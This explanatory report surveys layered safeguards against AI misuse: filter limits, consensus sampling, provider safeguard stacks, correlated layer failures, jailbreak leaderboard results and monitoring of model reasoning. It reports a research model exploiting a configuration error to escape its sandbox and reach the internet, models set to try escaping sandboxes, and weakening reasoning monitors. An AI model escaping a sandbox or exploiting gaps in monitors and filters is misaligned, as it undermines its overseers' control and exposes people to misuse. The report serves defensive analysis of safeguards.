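Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, argue that a filter that can query the model only a limited number of times will always let some harm through. One of their filters picks the least risky of several replies. With the largest Nemotron model, 24 percent of replies were harmful when the filter had one reply to choose from, 12 percent when it had 16, and 9 percent when it had 64. The rate was still falling, although they call this a plateau above zero. Both the filter and the harm labels relied on keywords.

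Their proof doesn't explain the remaining 9 percent either. It can hold only for filters that must return one of the model's replies, since a filter that always refused would block every harmful reply. Even for those filters, the unavoidable harm may be tiny. If half of a model's replies to a prompt were harmful, a filter choosing among 64 independent replies would have only harmful ones to choose from about once in 18 quintillion times.

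Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, offer a bound on risk without trying to recognise harm in the text. Their method uses k models, of which at least s should be safe, though nobody needs to know which ones. It draws a reply y from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability

a(y) = (average of the s lowest probabilities for y) / (average of all k probabilities for y)

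The method rarely accepts a reply to which only one model assigns a high probability, and it gives no answer after R failed attempts. The risk of an unsafe reply is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. For example, with three models, s = 2 and R = 10, if two models each produce an unsafe reply once in a million times, the combined risk is at most one in 100,000, however unsafe the third model is.

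The method needs each model's probabilities as well as its text. It often gives no answer if the safe models would phrase their replies differently, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the outputs of even harmless language models may overlap very little. The bound applies to one prompt at a time, so leaked information can still add up over repeated requests. The researchers expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, because an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in several models, whereas one jailbreak often works on many.

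## How deployed systems combine the layers

No filter catches everything, so companies that host models run several safeguards and rely on each to stop some of what the others miss. Security engineers call this defence in depth. How much it helps depends on whether the safeguards fail on the same attacks, and there is little public evidence about that.

### What providers stack

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 review from the AI governance institute GovAI, sorts current practice into five safeguards. Developers filter dangerous material out of the training data and later train the model to refuse. After deployment, they monitor its use and control who has access. They also test the model before release and use the results to help set the release conditions and design the other safeguards.

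Monitoring and access control can use chokepoints. Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's service, which can check the account, and every reply leaves from the provider's servers, where a classifier can scan and block it. Data filtering and refusal training also affect every output, but their effects are spread across the weights rather than applied at a single point. Testing before release is not part of the path from request to reply.

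Access control adds information that the text of a request may not contain. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reports OpenAI's argument that no single safeguard is enough for cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders use overlapping techniques. A maintainer and a thief may use much the same words to ask a model to find flaws in the maintainer's program. A provider that knows who is asking can sometimes tell them apart when a filter that reads only the words can't.

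OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring as safety measures. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what a model's actions can affect. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI applies these measures in three stages: research, employee use and public release. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage.

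During research, OpenAI trains models in a sandbox without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to escape it. The sandbox's network boundary is a chokepoint for actions because an agent must cross it to reach an outside computer. According to SecurityWeek, classifiers also read the model's internal activity at every token it samples and pass anomalies to automated investigators, which analyse its reasoning and tool use. A separate system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An agent can run many commands in that time, so this system limits damage more than it prevents it.

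OpenAI and Anthropic have both recently delayed releases because of safety concerns. OpenAI held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him explaining that the classifiers did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require. Anthropic evidently doesn't rely on refusal training to compensate for weak classifiers.

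### When a second layer helps

Suppose a model complies with 10 percent of attacks and an output filter misses 10 percent of harmful replies. An attack succeeds only if both fail:

P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(filter fails | model fails)

The last factor is the filter's miss rate on attacks that get past the model's defenses. If the model and the filter fail independently, this rate is still 10 percent, and 1 percent of attacks succeed. If the filter misses exactly the attacks that get past the model, the rate is 100 percent, and the filter adds no protection.

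Most real cases probably lie in between. For two layers with the same miss rate q, and a correlation r between their failures,

P(both fail) = q² + r q (1 − q)

With q = 0.1, a correlation of only 0.3 raises the result from 1 percent to 3.7 percent.

Two layers can fail on the same attacks even if nothing connects them, because some attacks are harder to stop than others. Suppose 90 percent of attacks are crude and each layer misses 1 percent of those, while the other 10 percent are well disguised and each layer misses 91 percent of those. Each layer misses 10 percent of attacks overall, but even if the layers fail independently within each group, 8.3 percent of all attacks get past both. An attacker who uses only disguised attacks succeeds 83 percent of the time.

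These calculations assume that either layer can block a reply alone. In Anthropic's cascade, a probe that needs little compute decides which exchanges a larger classifier checks, so a harmful reply gets through if either stage misses it. If each stage independently missed 10 percent of harmful replies, 19 percent would get through. Letting either layer block alone stops more attacks but also more harmless requests. Two layers that each stop 1 percent of harmless requests stop up to 2 percent together.

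### Evidence on whether failures coincide

To measure directly whether its filter and model fail independently, a provider would have to run the filter on attacks that had already defeated the model and count how many it missed. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published this figure for a released product. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun to estimate the risk that remains when several controls are combined.

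In red-teaming data from Cunningham and colleagues, combining their probe with a text classifier worked better than combining two text classifiers. This is some indirect evidence that layers fail together less often when they use different inputs, at least when nobody is trying to evade the probe.

One layer has also caught another's failure in practice. In September 2026, a research model at OpenAI exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The sandbox had failed, but the monitors detected the access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. This single case doesn't show how often monitors catch sandbox failures, particularly since a breach they missed might never become public.

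In SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, an early version's own refusals failed, but the filter hid the failure. SecureBio could detect this because OpenAI supplied variants with the same underlying model but different safeguards. SecureBio reported the problem on October 30, received updated versions on November 6 and finished its assessment before the November 17 release. Running the same attacks on such variants would also show how often the layers fail together.

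A single mistake can disable several layers at once. The setting that left Anthropic's contractor platforms unfiltered also turned off logging. Testing the accuracy of blocking and logging would not have revealed that both depended on this setting.

OpenAI's recent changes address this kind of failure. The company rearranged its network so that breaking into one workload isn't enough to reach the internet or internal systems. If the system that can halt research models becomes unavailable, their output stops automatically so that they don't run unsupervised.

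### The price of breaking four services

Companies mostly compare their safeguards with those of their own earlier models, which makes it hard to rank providers. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tested several companies' models with the same attacks in June and July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 attack techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and wrote software that could combine them in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together.

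The targets were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half had an openly stated harmful purpose, and the rest were for technical information with little or no legitimate use. The researchers first tried each combination on eight requests from each domain. If it worked on at least half of a domain's eight, they tried it on another 24 from that domain. If it again worked on at least half, they tried it on the domain's full set of 72. Combinations that succeeded on at least 75 percent of the full set counted as universal jailbreaks.

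| | Universal among 1,000 random combinations | Universal among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The cost is the average amount an attacker with FAR.AI's software would spend on random search. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports a cost of only $24 for cybersecurity, Grok 4.5's weakest domain. The figures for Claude and GPT are lower limits because the researchers found no successful attacks on them.

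Finding none among 1,000 random combinations does not rule out a true share of up to about 0.3 percent, which would be hundreds of thousands of the possible combinations. Timm and colleagues also left out methods that adapt an attack to the target's replies, which they consider particularly effective against the strongest safeguards.

The test probably undercounted jailbreaks on the weaker models too. Automated graders judged the replies, and they missed 23.6 percent of the attacks that human labelers marked as successful. If such misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked every time would appear to work 76 percent of the time, barely enough to count as universal. In biology the graders missed about a third, so the same attack would appear to work only 67 percent of the time, too low to count. Finding no universal biological jailbreaks among the expert combinations for Grok 4.5 is therefore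 weak evidence of good safeguards, although ten combinations did meet the threshold for the earlier Grok 4.3. Timm and colleagues acknowledge the undercount but argue that it doesn't affect the ranking, and the gap between 385 and zero is too large for grading errors to explain.

They also didn't measure whether the answers were accurate. Disguised requests had made Claude Opus 4 much less accurate, but Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss disappears as models become more capable, so providers can't rely on it.

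Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports a different measure, the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In November 2026, this chance was 1.4 percent for chemical weapons on GPT-6.2 Astra. On Gemini 4 Neon, it was 5.7 percent for chemical weapons and 6.2 percent for biological weapons. If attempts were independent, an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons would have about an even chance of at least one success after 50 attempts on the GPT model or 12 on the Gemini model. One success is far more limited than a universal jailbreak, so a model can fail some of these attempts and still do well in a test like FAR.AI's.

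### A minimum standard

Timm and colleagues propose a Minimal Standard for Safeguards based on their attack collection. It requires providers to deploy reasonable, current safeguards so that no known or easily found version of these attacks reliably produces usable help with weapons or cyberattacks. Attackers can defeat a failing model with techniques that other companies already stop, but passing doesn't certify a model as secure.

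The standard specifies which attacks a service must withstand and lets the provider choose the layers. Timm and colleagues recommend training models to put the developer's instructions above the user's, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring internal activations and written reasoning. They attribute the best results to more than a year of work on layered defences at Anthropic and OpenAI. This is plausible, but the test measured only whole services, so its results can't separate the effect of the filters from that of refusal training, which may also be stronger in Claude and GPT.

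Monitoring the reasoning might catch failures that an output filter misses. A user can ask the model to disguise its reply, but the model's private reasoning doesn't have to follow that instruction, so it may reveal a harmful answer that the reply conceals. This layer may be getting weaker. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how well monitors could use that model's written reasoning. The same model discovered unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and built working attacks on them, which increases the need for monitoring.

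### Hosted and open-weight models on one scale

FAR.AI tested only hosted models. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026) introduces a safety index that also covers open-weight models. It combines five evaluations, one of which tests whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques. The score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on refusals. Artificial Analysis limited the first version to harms that almost everyone condemns and left out matters of judgement such as bias.

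The evaluation tests hosted models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This reflects what a motivated attacker could reach, but a difference in scores can come from the models' training or from the filters around the hosted ones. For example, if a model refuses 70 percent of harmful requests and a filter stops four fifths of the rest, the hosted service would block or refuse 94 percent, while the same model run locally without the filter would refuse 70 percent. Separating the two causes requires counting the service's blocks apart from the model's own refusals.

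The index is therefore a reasonable guide for choosing a product but a poor guide to how well developers train their models to refuse. A company that deploys an open-weight model behind a good filter could get much better protection than the model's score suggests. Someone who wants to misuse that model can also fine-tune away its refusals, so they could meet less resistance than the score suggests.

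### What remains at each level of access

| Layer | User of a hosted model | Author of planted text | Fine-tuning customer | Holder of the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data filtering | active | active, seldom relevant | active | until retrained |
| Refusal training | active | active, seldom relevant | may be lost | until retrained |
| Blocking classifiers | active | active if they cover the harm | active | optional |
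| Monitoring | active | active | active, probes need retesting | optional |
| Access limits | active | apply to the user, not the author | active | none after download |

Every request to a hosted model faces all of its safety layers, but those layers cover only one company's service. Someone whom Claude refuses can try Grok instead. Knowledge that several models have is therefore only as well protected as it is in the least protected model the person can reach.

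Most of these layers are poorly suited to stopping planted instructions. A filter for weapons instructions is not designed to block an email that sends someone's private files to a stranger. The most important defences here are separating control tokens, training the model to treat documents as data, and limiting what the agent can do. A network boundary can block a forbidden connection whatever text led the model to attempt it.

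A fine-tuning customer can remove the model's refusals while the provider's filter keeps running. In the earlier example with two 10 percent miss rates, the model would then comply with nearly every attack, and the overall failure rate would rise to about 10 percent, the filter's own miss rate. A provider that offers fine-tuning therefore needs to know how well its filter works on its own. SecureBio's tests with separate configurations can help measure this.

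Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the safeguards outside the weights, and the developer can't restrict access to their copy. Only the effects of data filtering and refusal training come with the model. Further training can undo both, so the two layers can fail for the same reason, although data filtering takes far more training to undo.
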